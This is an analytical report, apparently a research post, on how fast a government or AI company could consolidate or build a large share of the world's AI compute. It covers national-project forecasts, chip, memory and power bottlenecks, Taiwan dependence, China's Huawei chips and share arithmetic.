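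Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a larger change that June. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, that leading developers would "voluntarily" merge, and that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He argued that private companies could not protect the technology from foreign spies, and that officials would refuse to let a chief executive control a decisive military technology.

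Two historical examples suggest very different speeds. In early 2020, American leaders went from dismissing Covid-19 to approving spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Government support for the atomic bomb came far more slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of government money, and an American committee ignored a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was possible. People could see hospitals filling up in 2020, while in 1940 the bomb was only a calculation. A project to mobilize AI compute might follow either course, depending on whether something frightening happens first.

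The forecast is also vague, which makes it hard to test. Aschenbrenner allows that the project might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, with the companies still privately owned. The May 2026 agreements could therefore be read as either ordinary procurement or the project's first stage.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes two consolidations of compute in more detail. In the first, in mid-2026, China gathers its leading AI companies around one developer, which gets almost half of the country's AI compute and more than 80% of its new chips. China has about 12% of the world's compute, so the project starts with roughly 6%. The second happens in late 2027, in one of the scenario's two endings. The American president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing the leading American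 developer and sell most of their compute to it. The leading developer's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%.

These figures are reasonably close to the real ones. The 12% for China is within the range of estimates, though it is more than twice the share Chinese companies own. OpenAI had 11–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, a little less than the fictional leader. The five largest developers together had 38–51%, so merging them could have produced a share near 50%, but only if the merger included nearly all their compute. The legal step is less realistic, because the Act doesn't clearly let the government force a company to sell its chips. However, an allocation order could have much the same effect without a sale, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

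#### Why a project may never come

Electricity, jet engines and computers all became essential to modern armies, yet no government took over the whole industry behind any of them. Armies buy these things from private companies and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the product has little use except as a weapon. If AI is more like electricity, a government could keep its military applications secret and let companies run the data centers.

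The case for government control is much stronger if a model can break into foreign networks or speed up its own development on the day it is finished than if it needs months of adaptation before it can help an army. Even if a model were useful immediately, officials could guard it and its researchers without taking half of the world's chips. They would want the chips only if they thought extra compute would bring a decisive lead.

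### How long a takeover would take

How long a government takes to decide depends mostly on whether there is a clear emergency. The War Production Board ended civilian car production within two months of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in 2020 the order to General Motors came about eight weeks after health officials declared an international emergency. Without such an emergency, American leaders took 20 months in 1940 and 1941, and more than two years for the atomic bomb. Two years have already passed since the commission called for a national AI project.

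How long a transfer takes depends on whether the companies cooperate. Companies have two or three weeks to reply to a rated order, and Anthropic's first block of compute from SpaceX took about a month. Moving a quarter of the world's compute would involve far more companies and customers, but officials could work on many sites at once. Resistance could add months, especially if a court blocked the first order and the government had to rewrite it or ask Congress for a new law.

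| Case | Decision lag | Transfer lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, clear emergency, companies cooperate | 2–8 weeks | 2–8 weeks | 1–4 months |
| United States, clear emergency, companies resist | 2–8 weeks | 2–6 months | 2½–8 months |
| United States, no clear emergency | 1–3 years, or never | 2–6 months | 14 months to 3½ years, or never |
| China, domestic compute only | 1–8 weeks | 2–8 weeks | 3–16 weeks |

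These ranges are judgments based on a handful of cases, and the Chinese row is the least certain because outsiders know little about how Beijing would decide. They leave out the integration lag, the extra time a project would need before unfamiliar chips did useful work. In a real emergency, American companies seem more likely to cooperate than resist, since the government would pay them and the Act would protect them from claims by customers they dropped. The developers that lost their compute to a rival would have the strongest reason to sue.

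## How quickly can new compute be built?

A government that took over every data center in its country would soon see its share of AI compute shrink if its rivals kept buying chips. To hold a large share for longer than a few months, an actor also needs a large part of the new supply. It can take other buyers' places in the queue for chips or try to make the industry produce more.

An actor can get new compute much faster by taking other buyers' places in the queue for chips than by expanding chip production. If it has a building and electricity, it can have finished chips running within weeks or months. Expanding production is slower because the factories that make the most advanced chips are already working close to their limit, most of their output already goes to AI, and a new factory takes four to five years to build.

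### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which machines print many processors, called dies, at once. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other companies' designs, makes most of the advanced dies. A wafer typically spends three to five months in the factory. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that deliver data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. Other companies build the finished chips into servers and ship them to data centers.

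A chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits the output:

Finished chips = the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

An Nvidia Blackwell chip needs two large dies and eight stacks of memory. If a government doubled the supply of dies but the supply of memory, which is already fully used, grew by 10%, Nvidia could make only 10% more Blackwells.

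The times in the table are approximate, and the growth rates for memory and packaging come from a 2025 forecast.

| Step | Typical time | Growth per year | What money or a priority order can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–5 months per batch | 1.7× for TSMC's newest processes | Take other buyers' places; new capacity takes 1–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 6 months | 1.65× | Take other buyers' places; new capacity takes years |
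| Advanced packaging | Several weeks | 1.65× | Add capacity within about a year |
| Server assembly and installation | A few weeks to 4 months | No clear limit | Shorten it with more staff and suppliers |
| Data center construction | 4 months in an existing building, otherwise 1–2 years | 3.3× (compute at the largest site) | Save some months |
| Power supply | 18 months on site, 30 months from the grid | 2.3× (power at the largest site) | Skip queues for equipment, permits and connections |

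The growth rates for memory and packaging come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean thought both industries could double their capacity each year, but that harder manufacturing would cut the real gain to 1.65-fold. Chips would also become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so compute would grow about 2.2-fold annually. Wafers seemed very unlikely to run short before 2028, because AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

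The projected overall growth rate was close to what followed, but wafers still ran short. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that hyperscalers would install more compute if they could, but that the industry lacks enough factories for advanced processors and memory. Earlier shortages were in packaging and data center power. A government that put all its effort into fixing one of these shortages would probably then be limited by another, much as American arms makers ran out of machine tools in 1941.

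Much of the growth in compute also comes from better chips, which a mobilization could do little to speed up. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026, only about 30% more. But the 2026 chips amount to 23 million H100e, or 3.9 H100e each. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, its average chip that year was worth about 1.9 H100e. On that assumption, performance per chip doubles in a year, partly because newer models contain more silicon. Designing a new generation takes years, so an emergency order could at best get more chips of existing designs.

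One customer's chip supply can grow much faster than the total when it has the wafers, memory and packaging. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Factories and customers had surely planned that jump well in advance.

### Converting phone chip lines

The closest equivalent of stopping car production in 1942 would be to stop making processors for phones and laptops. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving their AI chips to N3, a TSMC process that phone and computer makers were already using. Converting an N3 line is easier than converting a car plant because the same machines can make either phone processors or AI chips. Operators only have to change the masks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design. The first extra AI chips would appear after one production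 cycle, perhaps half a year including packaging.

The difficulty is that little of the line is left to convert. SemiAnalysis expected AI to take about 60% of N3 wafers in 2026, according to the investment blog ksinq (2026), and 86% in 2027. The most that a complete conversion could add is easy to calculate:

Largest possible gain = 1 ÷ AI's current share of the line

Giving AI every wafer would multiply its output by 1.67 if it already had 60% of them, but by only 1.16 if it had the 86% forecast for 2027. A mobilization that began at the end of 2026 would get a gain closer to the second figure, because chips from the converted lines would not be ready until well into 2027. The forecast comes from a single firm, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on its precision. If AI's share in 2027 were only 76%, the largest gain would still be 1.32. By contrast, the share of the American car industry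 working on defense rose about twelvefold between 1940 and mid-1942.

The market is already doing most of the conversion from smartphone chips to AI chips. The Decoder reports that when smartphone demand weakens, the freed capacity goes straight to AI chips. If a government took a year to decide whether to ban new phones, AI companies might have bought most of the wafers by then.

Other production lines could add some capacity. TSMC also makes phone processors on its next process, N2, and TrendForce expected N2 capacity to grow from 30,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. But an N2 line can't make an AI chip designed for N3 until the chip company redesigns it, which usually takes more than a year. N2 helps sooner by freeing up N3 capacity as phone makers move to the newer process.

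Memory is harder to convert. The Decoder reports that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary computer memory, and that the newest generation uses even more. A memory maker would have to give up at least three gigabytes of phone memory for each gigabyte of HBM, and it would need more stacking equipment. Memory is already scarce, so it could easily keep a mobilization from reaching even the 1.16-fold gain that the wafers allow.

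### Expanding and building chip factories

TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, but TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that demand was higher. TSMC was planning to raise prices by up to 15%. If customers accept the increase and still can't get enough wafers, an actor that simply offers more money will mainly get wafers that would have gone to other customers.

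The fastest way to add capacity is to refit an existing factory, as TSMC plans to do at Fab 15B. According to the newsletter Global Semi Research, the plant can use its current workforce and cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) to add 25,000 N3 wafers a month within a year. That is about 15% of TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026. With this and other additions, TSMC's N3 capacity in Taiwan could pass 200,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

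N2 capacity is growing faster. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) reports that TSMC expects capacity for N2 and a closely related process to grow by 70% a year through 2028. It calls opening five factory sections in a process's first year "effectively unprecedented". TSMC is thus already doing much of what an emergency program would require.

A larger upgrade takes about two years. Epoch AI estimates that the key machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and factories then need time to install them and get a high share of working chips. A new factory for leading-edge chips takes four to five years. American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, and permits and planning account for much of the rest. A determined government could cut the permit time. It could also pay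 for buildings before it had machines to put in them, as the United States did with arms plants in 1940.

The tightest long-term limit is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features of advanced chips and are made only by ASML. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the world will have about 700 of them by 2031. Largely because of this limit, it projects that growth in AI compute, measured in electrical capacity, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by then. Such long forecasts deserve caution, especially after Dean's mistake about wafers. But ASML's suppliers would have to expand before it could build many more machines, so an order placed in December 2026 would probably have little effect on chip output before late 2028.

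### Data centers and electricity

The fastest construction of a well-known data center was that of Colossus 1, which xAI built for 100,000 H100s in 122 days in 2024. The company put the chips in an existing factory building in Memphis and brought in mobile gas generators. It also ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that this project is unlikely to be representative of others. Colossus 1 is a better guide to what a government might do in an emergency, since a government can suspend the rules that slow other builders.

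A fast project under ordinary conditions takes about 16 months. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 16 months after construction began, and Amazon brought nearly 500 megawatts online for Anthropic in Indiana within 18 months. Epoch AI (2025) found that even sites of a gigawatt, the output of a typical nuclear reactor, can take two years or less.

Many of these times cover only the first phase, so they can understate how long a full site takes. Abilene had about 130,000 H100e in September 2025, and its developers expected it to reach a million in November 2026, about 29 months after construction began. An actor in a hurry would use each building as soon as it was ready, so the dates of the first and last phases both matter.

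Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined 20 large American sites and found that those with their own power plants took an average of 13 months to begin operating, while those that relied on the grid took 25. They raised their estimates for new projects to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the sample probably favors fast builders. A typical 100-megawatt site then needs about another year to reach full capacity.

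Even so, the largest site keeps growing quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the record for compute at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for electrical capacity has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Compute has grown faster than power because each new generation of chips performs more computation per watt.

#### Getting power sooner

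Grid connections take longest. In 2024, new power plants in the United States faced a median wait of 30 months for approval to connect, and recently completed ones had needed another 35 months to begin operating. Many data centers therefore start with gas turbines on site, but those are also scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. The average wait for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that the grid can carry it, is more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic.

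A priority order could speed up the supply of transformers more than the supply of chips. Much of the wait for a transformer is time spent behind other customers, so a buyer moved to the front might save a year or more. The displaced buyers would wait longer, including some utilities that need to replace old equipment. The United States also imports most of its large transformers, and an American order would not bind foreign factories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such orders could fail to work as intended because the technology changes so quickly. They prefer faster permits and grid connections. Texas approved the gas turbines at Abilene in 11 days, so an emergency law could save little permitting time in places that already welcome data centers.

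The existing grid may be the fastest source of extra power. Operators size it for the few hours of highest demand, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centers cut their use of the grid 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, the United States and Europe could add about 110 gigawatts of new data centers. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the beginning of 2026. A mobilized project could pause training runs during those hours or use batteries. It would still need local power lines and transformers, but it might not have to wait for new power plants.

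More money would probably save less time than one might expect, because companies already have strong reasons to hurry. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, delaying a $10 billion, 100-megawatt American data center by a year costs more than $500 million, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. Greater political control doesn't seem to help much either. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI first, yet a typical project there takes about 22 months to start, compared with 24 in the United States. The Emirati estimate depends heavily on one huge site, so the true difference could be larger.

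Assembly and installation take less time by comparison. CoreWeave cut its installation time from three months to weeks during 2025, and Epoch AI assumes four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use. An actor in a race could hire more technicians and prepare sites before the chips arrived, but this would save a few months at most.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead times. A company can rent less than $30 million worth of compute almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Buying $3 billion worth requires a new data center and takes one to two years, and $300 billion worth may require new chip factories.

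Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the whole industry, because investors would wait to see what one round of spending earned before paying for the next. OpenAI's compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

SpaceXAI's two largest sites closely match the physical part of the estimate. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in four months. Colossus 2 had no compute in February 2025, 280,000 H100e that October and about 1.1 million by the middle of 2026. It therefore took 16 months to reach roughly ten times the compute of Colossus 1, a year longer than Colossus 1 took. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two projects by one unusually fast builder.

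The slowdown had not come by late 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing at least threefold a year. When Epoch AI made its estimate, it expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, it projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different phases.

The main reason is probably that companies began the next site before the last one was finished, without waiting for results, and signed contracts years ahead. Longer lead times then delay each site, but new sites are still finished as often, as long as someone keeps funding them. A government in a race would not wait for profits either. But lenders' caution has so far limited construction less than Epoch AI expected, so removing it would help less. The shortage of wafers also suggests that the industry is now large enough to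 need new chip factories, the slowest step in the estimate.

### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its N3 wafers at Fab 18 in southern Taiwan, and its first two N2 factories are also in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona factory produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. This dependence on Taiwan limits the US government's power even in peacetime, because it can tell Nvidia which customers get its finished chips but can't order a factory in Taiwan to make more of them.

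A war over Taiwan or a blockade of it could stop most of the supply of new AI chips. Chips that had already left the island would keep reaching data centers for a few months, and after that the world's stock would barely grow. If the recent trend continues, buyers will add about 80 million H100e in 2027 to the roughly 50 million sold by the end of 2026. If shipments stopped in January 2027, the world would end the year with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had.

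If shipments of new chips stopped, every actor would keep roughly the share of compute it had at that point, and the only quick way to gain more would be to reassign, rent or seize existing chips. A country that expected a war over Taiwan would therefore have a reason to collect chips before it began.

Other factories could not fill the gap quickly. Intel's most advanced plant in Arizona can probably process about 40,000 wafers a month, less than a quarter of TSMC's N3 capacity. Chip designers would have to adapt their designs to Intel's process, and the plant would need HBM from South Korea, which might be difficult to ship during a war in the region.

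Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American economy. But Huawei could keep making AI chips through such disruptions, since it now relies mainly on Chinese factories. At its 2026 rate, though, it would need almost six years to make as much compute as Google owned at the end of 2025. A war could stop the American lead from growing, but it would not by itself give China the larger stock of compute.

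### China's chips and the Horinger data center

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Their total computing power would be 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Demand in China is far higher, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has therefore put off selling its AI chips abroad.

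Memory is the main bottleneck for China, because American export controls keep it from buying the best high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Chinese makers have only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory. About 430,000 more use Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out during the year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as China made for Huawei in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

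The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, while Nvidia would make about 57 million in 2027 if its output grew 2.5-fold again. But nobody expects a hundredfold increase, and both sources agree that China's domestic production can't close the gap soon. China's fastest way to add compute is to import chips, which requires US permission or smuggling. The Council calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

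Electricity is much less of a problem. China generates almost two and a half times as much as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the imbalance. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They then worked out which Huawei chips were available when each building opened. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. (If Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100e, as a higher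 estimate suggests, the share is closer to 5%.)

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023, the first AI building was running by June 2025, and the site reached its present size in August 2026. In those 34 months, Huawei installed less compute there than xAI installed at Colossus 1 in four months. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

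This does not prove that China builds slowly, because even a much faster builder would soon have run out of chips to install. Horinger alone had used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold.

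## How large a share could one actor reach in a month, a year and three years?

China's main problem is a shortage of new chips, which matter more the longer a mobilization lasts. In the first month, an actor's share depends almost entirely on which existing chips it can take over. At today's growth rates, new chips matter more than existing ones after a year, and after three years they are nearly all that matters.

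If conditions were mostly favorable, a single company might have a quarter of the world's operating compute working on one effort within a month, and about half within three years. The US government could reach 60% within a year, but it could also have none by then if it had not yet decided to act.

### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose an actor starts with a share s of the world's compute. Over some period the world's stock grows by a factor G, and the actor captures a fraction f of everything added. If the stock starts at 1, the additions come to G − 1, so the actor ends with s + f × (G − 1) out of a total of G:

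New share = (s + f × (G − 1)) ÷ G

Suppose an actor starts with 10% of the world's AI compute in a year when the total triples, as it did in 2025. If the actor captures half of the new compute, its share rises to (0.1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 3, or about 37%. If it captures all of it, its share rises to 70%. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not forecasts.

An actor's share of compute rises only if its share of new compute is larger than its share of existing compute. An actor with 10% of existing compute that buys 10% of the new chips stays at 10%, however fast its total compute grows.

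Growth has slowed a little since 2025. If buyers add about 80 million H100e in 2027 to the roughly 50 million sold by the end of 2026, the stock will grow 2.6-fold that year, or about 8% a month. The table uses that rate for the month and the year. For the three-year case, it uses elevenfold growth over the whole period, which assumes a slowdown after 2027. The actor again starts with 10%.

| Fraction of new compute captured | Share after a month | Share after a year | Share after three years |
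|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 11% | 19% | 24% |
| 50% | 13% | 35% | 46% |
| 100% | 17% | 65% | 92% |

An actor that took every new chip in the world for a month would raise its share of the world's AI compute by only 7 percentage points. To get a large share that quickly, it has to take over existing chips. Taking over 10% of today's stock adds 10 points at once, but that gain shrinks to about 4 points by the end of the year because everyone else keeps buying. Capturing an extra 10% of the year's new chips adds about 6 points by then.

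The formula assumes that the actor captures its fraction from the first day, although other buyers have already contracted for most of the chips due in the next few months. If the actor got none of the first quarter's chips and half of the rest, its share at the end of the year would be 29% instead of 35%. The formula also assumes that rivals don't respond and that such large purchases don't change the price of chips or the number made. It leaves out the months that sold chips can take to start running, and the differences between chips in software and memory.

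### The 2025 estimate for a national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that an American "AI Manhattan Project" could have 27 million H100e of compute by the end of 2027. They assumed that the project would put most of the country's AI compute under one organization, that Nvidia's revenue would keep growing on trend, and that the American share of world compute would stay the same. They concluded that the project could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times that of the largest run known at the time.

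They estimated the size of the run in two ways. First, they calculated how much computing NASA's peak share of GDP, $244 billion a year, would buy over three years. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year, and had the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. This gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Second, they estimated that running the 27 million H100e for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so their headline figure looks reasonable for that number of chips.

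However, the number of chips now looks far too low. If 72% of the 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 went to the United States, the country has about 36 million, and it probably passed 27 million in the second half of that year. On the current trend, it would have more than 90 million by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, but AI companies have since invested much more.

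Berg and Ho also estimated that consolidation without any new construction would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. That estimate has held up better. OpenAI had 11–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so a project with 72% would have had about 5 to 6.5 times as much as OpenAI. But a gain that large requires nearly every AI chip in the country. Merging only the five largest developers would have given 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. The gain also shrinks as the leading developer's share grows.

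#### How much power would it need?

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or 274 watts each, far less than the 1,275 watts per chip of the H100 server they started from. Their figure is lower partly because they assumed that chips would become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They also multiplied the total by the 40% utilization rate.

That last step is probably a mistake. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws much of its full power while it waits for data. The site's power supply also has to cover the moments when all the chips are busy. Without the utilization factor, the same calculation gives 18.5 gigawatts.

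Later measurements suggest an even higher power requirement. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, including cooling and other equipment. That is 1,500 watts for each of 20 million H100e, and at that rate 27 million would need about 40 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the requirement for 2027 is probably between 18.5 and 40 gigawatts, at least two and a half times the original figure.

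The correction matters most for a project that puts all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho considered that case because it is the hardest to power, and they argued that 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027 could cover it. Those plants could not supply the 18.5 gigawatts that a single cluster of 27 million H100e would need. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the top three sites at 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts. Even the higher figure of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 is about a fifteenth of what the cluster would need. A project that used existing data centers would have much less trouble, because those sites already have power.

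### Forecasts without a mobilization

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The corresponding figures are about 20 million, about 50 million and, if the current trend continues, about 130 million.

Dean also expected the leading company's share to rise to 15–20% by the end of 2027. He put that share at 9% around the end of 2025, and OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e was 9% of all the compute sold by then. For the year from April 2026, he put the leader's share at 14%. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI's power capacity would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would roughly quadruple its compute from a year earlier to about 7 million H100e, or 14% of what chipmakers have sold.

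If the leader reaches 20% at the end of 2027, it will have 20 to 26 million H100e, depending on how many of the chips are running. One company would then have acquired, through ordinary business, nearly as much compute as Berg and Ho expected from a national project.

Dean was less accurate about power. He forecast that AI data centers would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's later estimate. He also forecast that China would unite about 12% of the world's compute behind one effort, but little public evidence of that has appeared so far.

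An Epoch AI illustration from May 2026 starts with OpenAI and Anthropic together holding 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their combined share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

If the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they must get a share of each year's new chips that is one and a half times their share of compute at the start of that year. They would need 30% of new chips in the first year, which is plausible, and 95% in the fifth. In the sixth, they would need more chips than the industry made. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and expects the companies' growth to fall back toward the industry's, so the projections for the early years are much more believable than the 80%.

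Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. He thinks they will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

His reason is that they earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers. He says a megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year and has earned Anthropic as much as $50 million. Their spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's at $433 million in 2023, and its yearly rate in the third quarter of 2026 was about 90 times that.

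The formula gives the two companies about 26% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and 38% a year later. To pass half by the end of 2028, they would need about 60% of that year's new chips, which is a steep but not absurd rise. The interview also discusses a more extreme case in which they have 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028. They would have about 33 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and Patel expects the world to add roughly 70 in 2028, so they would need more than 90% of the additions. He calls that goal very aggressive and says they might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to reach it.

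Patel also mentions things that could slow the companies down. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much of their capacity. The developers might withhold their best models for safety reasons, which would reduce their income and their ability to outbid others. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic jointly hold most of the world's compute, they are rivals and neither controls the other's chips. One of them alone would probably have between a fifth and a third of the total.

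### What a government could buy

Epoch AI estimates that companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers in 2026. That equals 3% of American GDP, about four times the share that went to all of NASA during Apollo (0.8%). The Manhattan Project took 0.4% at its peak. These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the AI spending is worldwide and the GDP is one country's.

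A government that repeated Apollo would therefore be one large buyer among several. If it added $244 billion a year to a $1 trillion market, it would account for about a fifth of spending. If it started with no chips, paid the same prices as everyone else and didn't cause factories to make more chips, after a year it would have about 12% of the world's compute, which is probably less than OpenAI has now.

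To buy half of the new supply, the US government would have to match everyone else's combined spending. At the 2026 level, that would cost about 3% of GDP a year. Dylan Patel expects AI investment to reach about $2 trillion in 2027, which would raise the cost to about 6%. The United States spent a far larger share of GDP on the Second World War. But if the government and the other buyers each spent $2 trillion, they would mostly bid up the price of the same chips. A priority order would give the government the same place in the queue without a bidding war.

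### Could a wartime speedup come on top?

Buyers added 2.7 times as much AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, close to the 2.8-fold yearly growth in American fighter production during the Second World War.

If a mobilization multiplied the recent 2.5-fold growth in yearly additions by 1.4 to 2.2, the speedup Denain and Rivière found in past emergencies, additions would grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold. Buyers would then add about 110 to 180 million H100e in 2027 instead of 80 million.

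There are good reasons to doubt it. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x*, splits the industry's roughly threefold yearly growth into three parts:

3 ≈ 1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers that used to go to phones and PCs)

The largest part, 1.8, comes from conversion the market is already doing. The wartime multipliers also include a large one-time gain from conversion, so applying them to AI's current growth would count much of the conversion twice.

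The gain from shifting wafers to AI will also run out soon. If AI's part of TSMC's N3 wafers rises from 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, that multiplies growth by 1.43, and yearly additions of compute grow about 2.4-fold. The remaining wafers can then multiply growth by at most 1.16, which limits it to about 1.95-fold in 2028. With no wafers left to shift, growth falls to about 1.7-fold in 2029. In 2025, Dean expected wafer shortages to slow growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Multiplying that by his 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips also gives about 1.7-fold.

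This slowdown is why we assume elevenfold growth over three years. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow about 17-fold. The shares would hardly change, because after three years an actor's share is close to the fraction of new chips it captures. There is no clear sign of the slowdown yet. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

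If growth falls to 1.7-fold, a 1.4-fold wartime speedup would bring it back to 2.4-fold, about the present rate. A mobilization might therefore prolong today's pace without exceeding it.

In the first year, the remaining N3 wafers would allow output to rise by at most 16%. An actor that started with 10% of the world's compute and captured half of the normal supply would end the year with 35%. If it also captured all of the extra output, it would end with 40%. Getting ahead of other buyers would therefore raise its share far more (25 points) than making additional chips (5 points).

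Over three years a government might achieve more by paying suppliers to expand ahead of market demand. Dylan Patel thinks $10 billion would persuade Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, to expand faster. But he thinks someone would have to pay every other company in the supply chain too. He doesn't expect this to happen in the next two years, because the industry needs its capital elsewhere. A government could find the money, but it is much less certain that it could coordinate so many companies in several countries.

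### Bounds for three actors

The last table gives low and high bounds for the share of the world's operating compute that each actor could have working on one effort. Each period starts with the first call to mobilize, at the end of 2026. The bounds are judgments based on the share formula and the delays in earlier sections. They assume that the actor eventually goes ahead, that no war stops chip production in Taiwan, and that rivals keep buying as they do now.

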